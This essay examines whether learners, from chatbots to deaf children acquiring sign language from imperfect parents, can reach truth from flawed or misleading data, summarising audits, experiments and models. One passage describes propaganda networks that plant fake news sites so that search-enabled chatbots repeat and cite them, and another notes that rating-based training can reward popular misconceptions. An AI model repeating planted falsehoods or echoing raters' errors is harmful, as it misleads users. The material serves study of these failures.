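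Each NewsGuard audit tests chatbots on ten false claims. The company presents each claim in a neutral form, a leading form that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious form designed to get around safeguards, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

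These figures don't establish a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20% for July 2025, a month before the 35% figure. With ten claims per audit, two or three unusually convincing ones can change the result substantially, and testing more chatbots on the same ten claims doesn't reduce this problem much. The malicious prompts also test whether a chatbot will write a falsehood for someone who wants one, which the other prompts don't measure.

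The audits' failure rates don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in general, because the auditors choose false claims that are spreading. The rates may also understate the problem in other languages. In a seven-language audit, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals to answer as failures.

### Learned in training or found by searching

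A chatbot may repeat a false story because it learned the story in training, found it on a web page while preparing the answer, or accepted it as a premise of the question. Only the first is an effect of bad training data.

Dates can help show whether a chatbot's error came from its training data. If a model's training text ends in April and a story first appears in July, the model can't have learned the story in training. The false stories NPR used first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and all six chatbots could search the web, so many of their failures probably came from search results or the wording of the question. A cleaner test would be to ask the same model the same neutral question with web search on and off.

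Product changes may also explain part of the rise in NewsGuard's figures. Between the audits of August 2024 and August 2025, developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), both changes made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts but also amplified false claims. A model can therefore repeat more false claims without having learned new ones from its training data.

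A chatbot's citations are only a rough guide to where its errors came from. NPR found that Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned media more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may have caused these failures, or few other outlets may have covered the stories Claude got wrong. NPR also reports a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited pages.

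Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that a model's answers can improve greatly once fact-checking articles enter its training data. But publishing a correction doesn't guarantee better answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about false claims circulating online and got misinformation both before and after it had published articles about those claims.

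A chatbot's first answer may also be worse than the best it can do. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better response by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it. Better sources can also help, as the title of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* indicates.

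### Websites that feed falsehoods to chatbots

Some people publish false stories in forms that chatbots are likely to pick up. In 2024, John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow, was behind a network of websites that looked like American local newspapers. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's stories in about a third of their responses, and cited the fake newspapers as authoritative.

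The Decoder reports that in August 2025 NewsGuard tested chatbots with a claim from the Russian influence operation Storm-1516 that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, but pro-Russian websites had circulated a video that imitated its reporting. Six paragraphs into its answer, Meta AI did warn that it had found no official confirmation.

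These cases show that planted stories reach chatbots, but the stories may succeed mainly because nobody else has written about the subject. In a working paper that NPR describes, Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. For example, an invented quotation attributed to a Moldovan politician may appear on dozens of planted pages before any journalist has looked into it. A search then returns only those pages, whether or not they were written to influence chatbots.

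The two explanations overlap, because someone who wants to deceive a chatbot has good reason to choose a subject with little coverage. But if scarcity is the main cause, chatbots should rarely repeat planted stories about well-covered events, and failures should become rarer as reliable reports appear. If the planted sites are especially good at getting chatbots to use them, chatbots should repeat their stories even when reliable reports are easy to find.

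NPR's results fit the first explanation somewhat better. The chatbots all rejected the story about the monastery, a World Heritage Site whose shelling was a major news event. Overall, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search engines linked to them, so chatbots did not seem unusually likely to cite such sites. But Full Fact's finding that errors can outlast a published correction shows that a scarcity of reliable coverage isn't the whole explanation. A direct test would compare planted stories that differ only in how much reliable coverage they have.

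### How much new text machines write

Propagandists also use language models to write more articles. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has increased its output this way. No dependable figure exists for the share of new web text that language models write.

Mathematics offers a partial measure of how much AI-written text people publish online. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The 25% figure excludes papers whose authors used AI without mentioning it, but it can include papers in which AI wrote none of the text. Mathematicians are also not typical of people who publish on the web.

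Estimates for the wider web must rely on software that guesses whether a machine wrote a page, which raises the same problem as the clinic's faulty records. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written pages and flags 35% of all new pages. The true share of machine-written pages is 40% if the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, but 31% if it wrongly flags 15% of them. The detector's error rates may also change with every new language model, and many pages fit neither category because they are partly human-written and partly machine-written.

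Even if researchers knew exactly what share of web pages is AI-generated, they couldn't tell from that alone how much the text harms training, because the risk of model collapse also depends on how the pages were made and on what developers keep and check.

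## People who learn from poor sources

Children also learn their first language from imperfect data, because the people around them make mistakes. *From Seed to System*, a study of a young sign language, points out that children never observe other people's grammar, only the utterances it produces. If a child ends up speaking more correctly than their parents, though, the child may have learned the correct forms from neighbours or at school.

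Some deaf families make it possible to rule this out. Only 5% to 10% of deaf signers are native users of a sign language, according to *Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016). Many deaf children therefore learn American Sign Language (ASL) entirely from parents who took it up late and sign with many errors. ASL is a natural language, not a simplified code for English. Natural sign languages share many characteristics with spoken ones and have some of their own, such as the grammatical use of space (Lillo-Martin and Henner, 2020).

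### A child who signed better than his parents

Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied a deaf boy they called Simon, whose deaf parents had both learned ASL after the age of 15. Nobody else signed ASL to him. When he was seven, Singleton and Newport tested him on the parts that make up a sign and compared him with his parents and eight children whose parents were native signers. In a sign for something moving, the movement and location show how and where the thing moves, and the handshape shows what kind of thing it is, such as a vehicle.

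Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in a mathematical paper that is also called *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, give some of the scores by type of form:

| Form | Parents used it | Simon used it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct movements and locations | 65–75% of the time | about 20 points more often |
| Correct handshapes for a secondary object | 40% | 59% |
| Correct handshape for "plane" | 28% | 67% |
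| An incorrect handshape for "vehicle" | 57% | 73% |

Simon did as well as the children of native signers on movements and locations, but less well on handshapes. He was on average no more accurate than his parents on handshapes for the main object in a sign.

Simon's parents both used the same wrong handshape in the sign for "vehicle", his father 67% of the time and his mother 47%. Simon used it more often than their average, which made his signing more regular but further from standard ASL. The error is also good evidence that he wasn't learning from a fluent signer as well, who would have shown him the correct handshape.

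Simon could also learn a correct form that his parents rarely used. One parent produced the right handshape for "plane" 44% of the time and the other only 11%. If they had used a single wrong form the rest of the time, it would have been far more common than the right one. Mandelshtam and Komarova point out that a correct form can still be the most common if the errors are divided among several wrong ones. Language models that learned from many sources with different false beliefs also benefited from having the errors spread out.

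Simon's handshape scores may also have been lower because these forms are complicated. Even children with fluent parents learn them late, so at seven Simon may have been behind rather than at the limit of what he could learn, but a test at one age can't show which was the case.

Ross and Newport followed Simon over time and found a similar outcome in three other deaf children, whose hearing parents had learned ASL late (cited in Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009, *Getting it right by getting it wrong*).

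### How a simple learner could do this

A child who copied the first version of each sign they saw would be perfectly consistent, but wrong whenever that version was a mistake. A child who kept count of every version and used each as often as their parents did would make just as many mistakes. Mandelshtam and Komarova looked for a simple method that avoids both problems.

Their learner divides a fixed number of points, L, between two competing forms and uses each form in proportion to its points. If a form has seven of ten points, for example, the learner uses it 70% of the time. Whenever the source uses a form, the learner moves one point to that form from the other, unless that form already has all the points.

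Suppose the source uses the first form with probability ν, which is above one half, and let λ = ν/(1 − ν). After many examples, the learner's average use of that form is

P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)].

With ten points, a learner whose source uses a form 70% of the time ends up using it about 93% of the time. The points move towards the common form more often than away from it, so most of them end up there, and only a run of exceptions can move them back. Here λ is 2.33, so over a long time the learner has all ten points on the common form 2.33 times as often as it has nine.

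With only two points, the same form rises to 75%, and with 20 points to 96%. But more points slow learning, because each example changes the learner's behaviour less. A less consistent source also slows learning, which fits Singleton and Newport's suggestion that Simon's handshapes at seven resembled those of younger children with native signing parents.

A form that the source uses 57% of the time, like the parents' wrong handshape for "vehicle", rises to about 74% with ten points, close to Simon's 73%. The match is weak evidence because a modeler can choose the number of points to fit the result. The model shows that a learner can outperform an inconsistent source without inborn knowledge of grammar, but not that children learn this way.

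The same process can build up over generations. If each new learner had ten points and learned only from the one before, a form that began at 57% would reach 74%, then 95%, then 99%. This would remove scattered mistakes in a few generations, but also any correct form that started in the minority.

### Invented languages in the laboratory

Because nobody can give a child faulty language for years as an experiment, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught volunteers small invented languages in which one feature was unreliable. In the first experiment, 40 adults watched filmed scenes and heard a sentence about each one. They had six sessions of almost half an hour each, with no explanation of the grammar. The language had 51 words, including two determiners (words like "the" or "a") that followed the noun. Depending on the group, 45%, 60%, 75% or 100%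 of the nouns, chosen at random, had a determiner.

When the adults then described new scenes, they used determiners, on average, about as often as they had heard them. Some individuals could have followed a strict rule without it showing in the average, so Hudson Kam and Newport looked at each person's sentences. In every group that had heard inconsistent determiners, at least three quarters of the adults used them inconsistently too.

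The inconsistency did not affect the rest of what they learned. The adults averaged 14.85 out of 16 on a test of the other grammar rules, and the groups with unreliable determiners did no worse than the group with reliable ones.

In the second experiment, Hudson Kam and Newport taught a simpler language, with 17 words and one determiner, to eight adults and 15 children. The children's average age was about six. Seven of the children heard the determiner after 60% of the nouns in sentences. Five of these seven followed a strict rule when they spoke, but only one always used the determiner, while the other four never used it.

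Although the children seem to have chosen the less common form, they may have picked up the more common one. They had also heard every noun on its own in the vocabulary lessons. Counting those lessons, only 35% of the nouns they heard had a determiner, so leaving it out was more common.

Children did worse than adults when the input was consistent. Of the eight children who heard a determiner after every noun in a sentence, only four learned to use it every time. Two never used it, one used it inconsistently, and one used it only in sentences with an object, a rule the language didn't contain. All four adults in that condition got it right. A tendency to impose rules, which can remove errors from bad data, can therefore also introduce errors into clean data.

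The children's judgments also differed from their speech. They rated sentences by pointing to happy or sad faces, which Hudson Kam and Newport scored from 1 to 4:

| After hearing the determiner with 60% of nouns | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner in the right place | 3.54 | 3.81 |
| No determiner | 2.52 | 3.06 |
| Determiner in the wrong place | 2.50 | 1.50 |

Most of these children never produced the determiner, yet as a group they gave the highest ratings to sentences that contained it. They had evidently learned more about it than they showed when speaking. But they rated sentences without a determiner, which they had often heard, no higher than sentences with a word order they had never heard. The adults clearly distinguished the two.

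The groups were small, with only four adults in each condition, and the difference between children and adults in the second experiment was not statistically significant by itself. It became highly significant when Hudson Kam and Newport compared the children with the adults from the first experiment. Newport describes a later experiment with a similar contrast, in which one determiner followed 67% of the nouns and another followed the remaining 33%. Adults reproduced these proportions almost exactly, while children used the more common determiner about 90% of the time.

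### When adults also make a language regular

The parents of a child like Simon sometimes leave a form out and sometimes replace it with one of several wrong ones. Hudson Kam and Newport tested this kind of inconsistency in a 2009 study. Sixty adults in five groups all heard the main determiner with 60% of nouns. With the remaining nouns, one group heard nothing in its place, while the others heard two, four, eight or 16 different substitutes, all equally common within a group. In the group with 16 substitutes, each appeared only 2.5% of the time, so the main form was 24 times as common as any one substitute.

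The adults again reproduced the inconsistency when there were few substitutes, but used the main form almost all the time when there were very many. Rarity alone does not explain this, because in another experiment adults learned several rare determiners correctly when each appeared in a predictable context. Adults regularised the language when the substitutes were both numerous and unpredictable. Children nearly always regularised inconsistent forms, whether the inconsistency was simple or complex.

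By comparison, a language model sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would use the main form 69% of the time if there were one alternative at 40%, and 97% of the time if there were 16 at 2.5% each. But the adults did not behave as if they had one fixed temperature, because they hardly favoured the main form at all when there was a single alternative.

The contrast also appears outside language. In older experiments, people watched two lights and guessed which would flash next. If one light flashes 70% of the time at random, the best strategy is to choose it every time and be right 70% of the time. Most adults instead chose it on about 70% of the trials, so they were right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Young children were more likely to keep choosing the common light, and adults also favoured it more strongly when there were three lights.

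Matching the frequencies has an advantage, however, because a learner who keeps track of the rarer form can later notice that it has its own use. Newport reports that children can learn both a common and a rare determiner if each has a predictable context, so they do not ignore rare forms altogether.

Learners also have expectations that don't come from the data they are given. In most of the world's languages, the words and phrases that modify a noun tend to stand on the same side of it. In an experiment by Culbertson and colleagues that Newport describes, adults learned invented languages with variable word order. Their own sentences shifted slightly towards this pattern, even when the language they were learning mostly broke it. An expectation like this helps when the data contain errors and the true rule is typical, but it makes the learner less accurate when the true rule is unusual.

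### A language without fluent teachers

Simon's parents made mistakes in a language that other people used fluently, but the first deaf schoolchildren in Managua, the capital of Nicaragua, had no developed sign language to learn. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) describes what happened after a school for deaf children opened there in 1977 with 25 pupils. By 1983, it and a vocational school for adolescents together had more than 400 deaf students. The teachers had little success teaching them to lip-read and speak Spanish. But the children gestured to one another on the buses and in the school grounds, and a simple sign language began to form.

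New pupils arrived every year and learned from those already there. Senghas and Coppola used this to find out who was developing the grammar. If experience and maturity mattered most, the older signers who had been there longest should have had the most systematic grammar. If young children were responsible, the most systematic signers should have been those who arrived young and in later years, when they had earlier pupils' signing to build on.

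Senghas and Coppola asked 24 signers to watch a two-minute cartoon and retell the story to another deaf person. Thirteen had joined the community by 1983 and 11 afterwards. They recorded how often and why signers moved a sign away from its neutral position in front of the chest. A signer might direct "see" and "pay" to the same side to show that the same man was seen and paid. Signers also moved signs for other reasons, such as to introduce a new character.

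Signers who had joined the community by the age of 10 used these shifts about twice as often as those who had joined when they were older. The later cohort used them to link signs to the same person or thing 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 for the first cohort. Other uses did not increase. The difference between cohorts came from signers who had joined by the age of 10, and was not detectable among those who had joined when they were older.

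The later cohort therefore went beyond the signing it learned from, despite averaging only eight years of exposure to the language, compared with 14 for the first cohort. The children took a device with several uses and made one of those uses more systematic, which is more than repeating a common form.

Each comparison between cohorts within an age group involved only eight people, and some of the differences barely reached statistical significance. Senghas and Coppola also had no recordings of the signing the second cohort saw as young children, so they used the first cohort's later signing as a stand-in.

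Deaf children who have no contact with other signers can also invent gesture systems with a regular order, which their mothers' gestures lack. But Senghas and Coppola knew of no one who had created a complete language alone. They suggest that one childhood may be too short, while successive groups of children can each add to what the last one made. In Nicaragua, passing the language from one group of learners to the next added structure, whereas language models trained on one another's output tend to lose rare information.

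### Too little language, or language too late

Children can overcome a great deal of inconsistency in the language they learn from, but a lack of early language does more lasting harm. Most deaf children grow up in homes with a spoken language they can't fully hear, even with hearing aids or other devices, so many of them start learning a first language later than hearing children.

Berk (2003), in *Sensitive Period Effects on the Acquisition of Language*, studied two deaf children, MEI and CAL, whose exposure to ASL began late. They made more errors than two children who had grown up with ASL, mostly in the class of verbs that change form to show grammatical relationships, such as who did something to whom. MEI and CAL also had trouble with changes to the usual word order and with leaving out a subject or object when the context made it clear. Other research has found that late learners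 generally understand basic word order, so late exposure does not affect all parts of grammar equally.

People who start learning a language late may never fully master it. Hudson Kam and Newport cite studies of people who had used a second language regularly for years and still left out required endings unpredictably. Simon's parents and the Nicaraguans who joined the signing community after the age of 10 are other examples.

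Unlike the order of the paper slips, the timing of language input evidently matters. Simon saw correct movements and locations only about 70% of the time, but he saw them from the start, and the correct form was usually the most common. A child who sees no signs has no most common form to learn, and seeing ASL years later does not fully make up for that.

These comparisons are observational, and Berk studied only two late-exposed children. A child without accessible language also misses much else, including most conversation with their family, so the comparison with Simon can't separate the harm of missing grammatical examples from other effects of isolation. The children also differed from Simon in both the kind of bad data and the amount of good data they received, since Simon received many thousands of correct forms along with the wrong ones.

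### A regular rule and a true belief

Learners can make a language more regular without making it correct. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) describe a study by Kotsinas of immigrant children in Stockholm who learned Swedish mainly from their parents and other immigrants, who had all learned it late. The children's Swedish was more consistent than the adults', which varied a lot, but it was still a different variety from the one other people in the city spoke.

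This may not matter much for a language, because its speakers determine its rules. If every child in Nicaragua adopts a new use of space, that use becomes correct. Simon's handshape for "vehicle" was wrong only because a larger community of signers used another one. Children who favour the most common form will usually agree with one another, which is most of what they need to share a language.

But if most people are wrong about a fact, the tendency that made Simon better than his parents misleads the learner, as voting does when most judges are wrong. Adults who reproduced the disagreement would at least preserve evidence that the answer was in doubt.

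When people learn facts, someone else may also choose which evidence they see. O'Connor, Weatherall and colleagues have simulated communities of scientists in which a propagandist misleads the others by sharing only selected genuine results. A simple calculation shows how this can work even if every report is true.

Suppose an old treatment helps 50% of patients and a new one helps 60%. A company that sells the old treatment pays for 100 studies of the new one, each with ten patients. By chance, the new treatment will help four patients or fewer in about 17 of these studies. The company publishes only those 17. Independent researchers run 20 studies of the same size and publish them all.

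| Published results | Patients | Helped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent studies | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Company's selection | 170 | 61 | 36% |
| All together | 370 | 181 | 49% |

A scientist who combines all the published results will conclude that the new treatment is slightly worse than the old one. More research doesn't help if the company's studies increase at the same rate, because the combined figure stays at 49%. In that case, the published data limit what the scientist can learn, even though every number in them is accurate.

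Larger studies make the selection much harder. If the company divided the same 1,000 patients into ten studies of 100, each study would have less than a 2% chance of finding that the new treatment helped fewer than half. The company would have about a 16% chance of getting even one result it wanted to publish.

Knowing how many studies the company ran would also help. If the new treatment were no better than the old one, about 38 of the 100 small studies would have found that it helped four patients or fewer. Only 17 did, which suggests a success rate near 60%. The misleading results and the number of unpublished ones are therefore enough to estimate the true success rate. A public register that lists every study before it begins would show how many went unpublished.

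Without a register, scientists have to judge how much to trust the company. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that even slight doubts about a source's reliability can leave people in lasting disagreement. Ignoring all industry research would protect the scientists in this example, but it would also discard honest studies.

A simulation can handle cases too complicated for a calculation like this one, such as scientists who hear from only some of their colleagues and choose their next experiment based on what they hear. It can show that an outcome follows from stated assumptions, and which of them the outcome depends on. In this example, the outcome depends heavily on study size and doesn't require fabrication. Only observation can show how often companies behave this way and how real scientists respond.

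## How far the comparison between people and machines goes

People like Simon sometimes do better than the sources they learned from, which suggests an argument about machines:

1. Intelligent people often reach true beliefs despite being surrounded by misinformation.
2. They manage this because they are intelligent.
3. A sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore reach true beliefs from misleading data.

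An argument of the same form leads to the opposite conclusion. Clever people who grow up with falsehoods often defend them, and more skilfully than their neighbours do. By analogy, a clever machine that learned from falsehoods would defend them too.

Both arguments start from something that really happens, but neither accounts for how often it happens, and both rest on the assumption that its cause in people is also present in machines.

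### The people nobody remembers

Chladni is famous because he was right that stones fall from the sky. Many of the educated people who dismissed reports of such falls were also intelligent, but few are remembered for it.

Suppose everyone in a country hears the same false story, and 50 of its 1,000 exceptionally clever people see through it, as do 1,000 of the other 100,000 people. Intelligence helps in this example, since clever people are five times as likely to see through the story (5% against 1%), but it is usually not enough, since 95% of them still believe it. Someone will find the hopeful argument convincing after reading biographies of the 50, but will prefer the gloomy one after debating the other 950.

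In the hopeful argument, intelligence also gets credit for things that other advantages made possible. Chladni had a large library and reports from many countries. An equally clever person who had heard only one villager's story would have had little reason to believe it.

### Testing an idea by trying to break it

Clever people keep false beliefs partly because they look for evidence in favour of what they already think. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, which they could discover by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes", which doesn't reveal the mistake. They would discover it by trying 1, 2, 3, which also gets a "yes" but doesn't fit the rule they suspect.

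Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 eventually found it. The six had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar game with various rules. Most models also tended to propose sets that fitted their guesses, and the models that did this less found the rule more often. But a model can improve at the game without testing its guesses more critically. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio of sets that contradicted its guess to sets that fitted it fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

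This gives the gloomy argument some support, but the habit can be changed. Psychologists had developed instructions to help people with this task, such as proposing a set that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. Such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the models that reasoned at length. Proposing a set that fits the guess can also be useful, because if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, the answer may be "no", which refutes the guess.

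People also defend falsehoods because their friendships, income or reputation depend on them. Training a model to predict the next word doesn't give it such a stake, though the model learns to write what partisans would write.

Later training can give a model something more like a stake in its answers, because developers often have people rate those answers and train the model to earn better ratings. Suppose 60% of the raters share a misconception, and every rater approves only answers that match their own view. Raters then approve wrong answers 60% of the time and right ones 40%, so training favours the misconception.

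### Passing on beliefs and finding out what is true

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) object to the comparison itself. They argue that language models are less like people than like writing, print or libraries, which pass on what people already know. Transmission preserves a belief whether or not it is true, while truth-seeking tests beliefs against the world and revises them. Children do both, since they copy useless steps in a demonstration but also experiment. Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in the training of language models is designed for truth-seeking.

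They tested this with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot works, because its round base can be traced. In a separate task, participants chose the object that goes best with the compass.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the object that works when asked to solve the problem |
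|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |

The models were nearly as good as people at association, but worse at finding a new use for an object. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4 trailed the children by less than the children trailed the adults, and that nobody takes the children's lower score to mean they can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems with four options each. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, chose correctly 86.0% of the time when told to evaluate each option separately, compared with 88.2% for people. The difference was not statistically significant. With nine options and no such instruction, GPT-4o scored 71.0% and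 people scored 79.1%.

The earlier gap therefore depended partly on which model researchers tested and how they asked. But GPT-4o had also learned from images, so its success doesn't show that text alone is enough. It also did very badly on one problem that most people solved, how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The answer was to use a ruler, which GPT-4o classed as too blunt. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn what a ruler does to a cucumber without handling either.

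### Choosing a test and watching one

Yiu and colleagues also used a machine that lights up when the right blocks, called blickets, are on it. Four-year-olds who could play with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets, but language models given the children's observations in words did not work out how the machine operated.

A simpler version shows why being able to act matters. Suppose a learner only ever sees the red and blue blocks on the machine together, and the machine always lights up. It might respond only to the red block, only to the blue one, to either, or only to both together. More observations of the same kind would not show which, so these data limit what a passive learner can find out, even though every observation is accurate. A learner that can act can settle the question by trying each block alone, because each explanation predicts a different pair of results.

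Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, returned to the task with adults and newer models. Gopnik was also an author. This time the models could choose their own tests. There were four objects, and either any of the right ones would start the machine or it needed all of them. This table gives the share of attempts that identified both the objects and the rule:

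| | Machine needs all of them | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 beat the average adult, so it is no longer true that language models in general fail this task. But its score comes from 24 attempts per rule, covering only six different arrangements. Models may also have been trained on earlier papers about blickets, which Yiu and colleagues found models citing in 2023. Most of the other models did much worse when the machine needed several objects. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), an earlier study found the same tendency in language models and noted that it resembles adults' bias more than young children's open-minded exploration.

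Samiei and colleagues also had some adults watch other people's tests and results. When the machine needed all the right objects, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. The watchers had the same information as the people they watched, so missing data can't explain their lower score. They may have found it harder to use results from tests they had not chosen. A machine learning system would not necessarily have the same difficulty.

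### Learning to experiment by reading

Pretraining is passive, because the model doesn't select its training text or get feedback from its own actions. But the text includes reports of other people's experiments, which may teach a model how to run its own. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* by training a small network to imitate an expert.

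The expert changed each of five variables, A to E, to see what it affected, and then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. D never affected E in the training examples, but it had a strong effect on E in the test. The network ran the experiments, found and used the new link, and got results close to the best possible. Passive training had taught it how to experiment, but it could not have found the link without experimenting during the test.

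A language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict text, could also apply such a strategy to new cases when its prompt contained worked examples with explanations.

A model that predicts well may not have understood the causes. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models data from invented systems, so that they could not rely on remembered facts. With six variables and no chance to experiment, GPT-5.2 got 92% of the tasks right. But it scored only 0.471 for identifying which variables affected which others, where 1 means that no link is missing or invented. A model like this may be wrong as soon as someone changes part of the system.

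People also seem better at carrying a lesson to a new situation. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people from a 2018 study on a task that required finding three ways to open a door by pushing levers in the right order. People needed 20.7 attempts on average. With a text description of the room, three models needed fewer, with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each taking about 16 and Gemini 3 Flash taking 9.

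People who had solved an earlier room needed 33% fewer attempts than people without that experience in a new room with a different layout but the same underlying structure. Gemini improved by 19% after reading the solutions to an earlier room, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than before. People improved from the first solution on, while the models improved, if at all, only after finding one solution in the new room.

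The comparison is not quite fair, because the people had opened the earlier door themselves and the models had only a written description of how to do it. Gemini also had less room to improve, since three solutions take at least three attempts. Still, solving a problem in one setting is weak evidence that a model will recognise the same problem in another.

### How much people and models read

Language models are trained on far more words than any person encounters. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), children hear roughly 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and 30 to 40 million at most by age three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses a lower rate, which gives 24 to 84 million by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the total for a college-aged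 adult at about 350 million.

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) estimate in *Baby Scale* that a young child hears 10 million to 100 million words. They report that large models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, which is 10,000 to 1 million times as many. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) calculates that a person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 820,000 years to hear as much language as one small Llama model was trained on.

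This partly reflects how slowly models learn. Frank analysed vocabulary reports on 1,841 children with a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, every word a child hears contributes equally, and a child who is 10% older has 10% higher odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. When κ is 11, being 10% older nearly triples the odds (1.1¹¹ ≈ 2.9), so children evidently learn more from each word they hear as they grow.

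Small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children showed no such acceleration, with values of κ close to 1. Children's brains mature during these years, and children also use the language they already know to learn more. Frank's analysis can't separate these two causes of children's acceleration.

Children also learn from what they see, touch and do. A child who hears "careful, it's hot" can feel the cup. Feng and colleagues trained small models on 2.8 million tokens of conversation from 20 families. One model chose the grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but did no better than guessing on a test of basic knowledge about the world. The training text was less than most children hear, so more conversation might have helped, but the model still couldn't see or touch what the words described.

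### Many sources that may be one

Training on so much text lets a model compare far more sources than a person can. The comparison is useful only if the sources are independent, which is hard to confirm from the text alone. A person can phone two newspapers and ask where each got its story, but a model in pretraining can only look for signs of copying.

Shared mistakes are one such sign. Suppose two websites each get 10% of questions wrong, independently, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. They will give the same wrong answer to about one question in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they give the same wrong answer to 50 questions in a thousand, they almost certainly copied from each other or from a common source.

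But counting wrong answers requires knowing which answers are wrong. Two accurate websites will agree on nearly everything whether or not one copied the other, so their agreement is little evidence of copying. The same problem arises for a model that has learned which sources to trust, because several of those sources may rely on a single report.

### Where a quick check exists

Tools remove some of these differences between people and models. A model that can run programs, search for documents or direct experiments is no longer limited to what others chose to write down. When a reliable program scores the model's answers, training also rewards the model for being right rather than for matching the text.

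These advantages depend on how long it takes to check an answer. A proof checker may take seconds, so a model could try an answer and correct it 1,000 times in a day. If each attempt required a five-year medical trial, 1,000 attempts would take 5,000 years. Researchers can run many trials at once, but they can't use the results of one to design another that has already started.

In fields where outcomes take a long time to appear, researchers often measure a quicker substitute. They may test whether a drug lowers blood pressure instead of waiting to see whether it prevents deaths. A model trained on the substitute could become very good at finding drugs that lower blood pressure without preventing any deaths.

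There may never be a decisive way to check the answers to some questions. Nobody can rerun a country's history with a different economic policy, and if the only records of a private conversation are lost, no experiment will recover what the speakers said. A model can still look for contradictions in what people wrote, as a historian does, but this won't expose a false account that is consistent.

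In fields where results take a long time to confirm, researchers can partly avoid the wait by testing models trained only on old text, such as talkie, on discoveries that scientists have since confirmed.

### What to look for in a new case

The hopeful analogy shows that a learner can end up with truer beliefs than most of its sources. The gloomy one shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee this. Neither gives the probability for a particular machine, but together they suggest what to ask about it:

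- Do the sources make different mistakes, or do most of them make the same one?
- Is the right answer somewhere in the data, or can the learner work it out from what is there?
- Did the sources reach their conclusions separately?
- Can the learner choose a test that might prove it wrong, and see the result?
- Does training reward correct answers, or answers that people already agree with?

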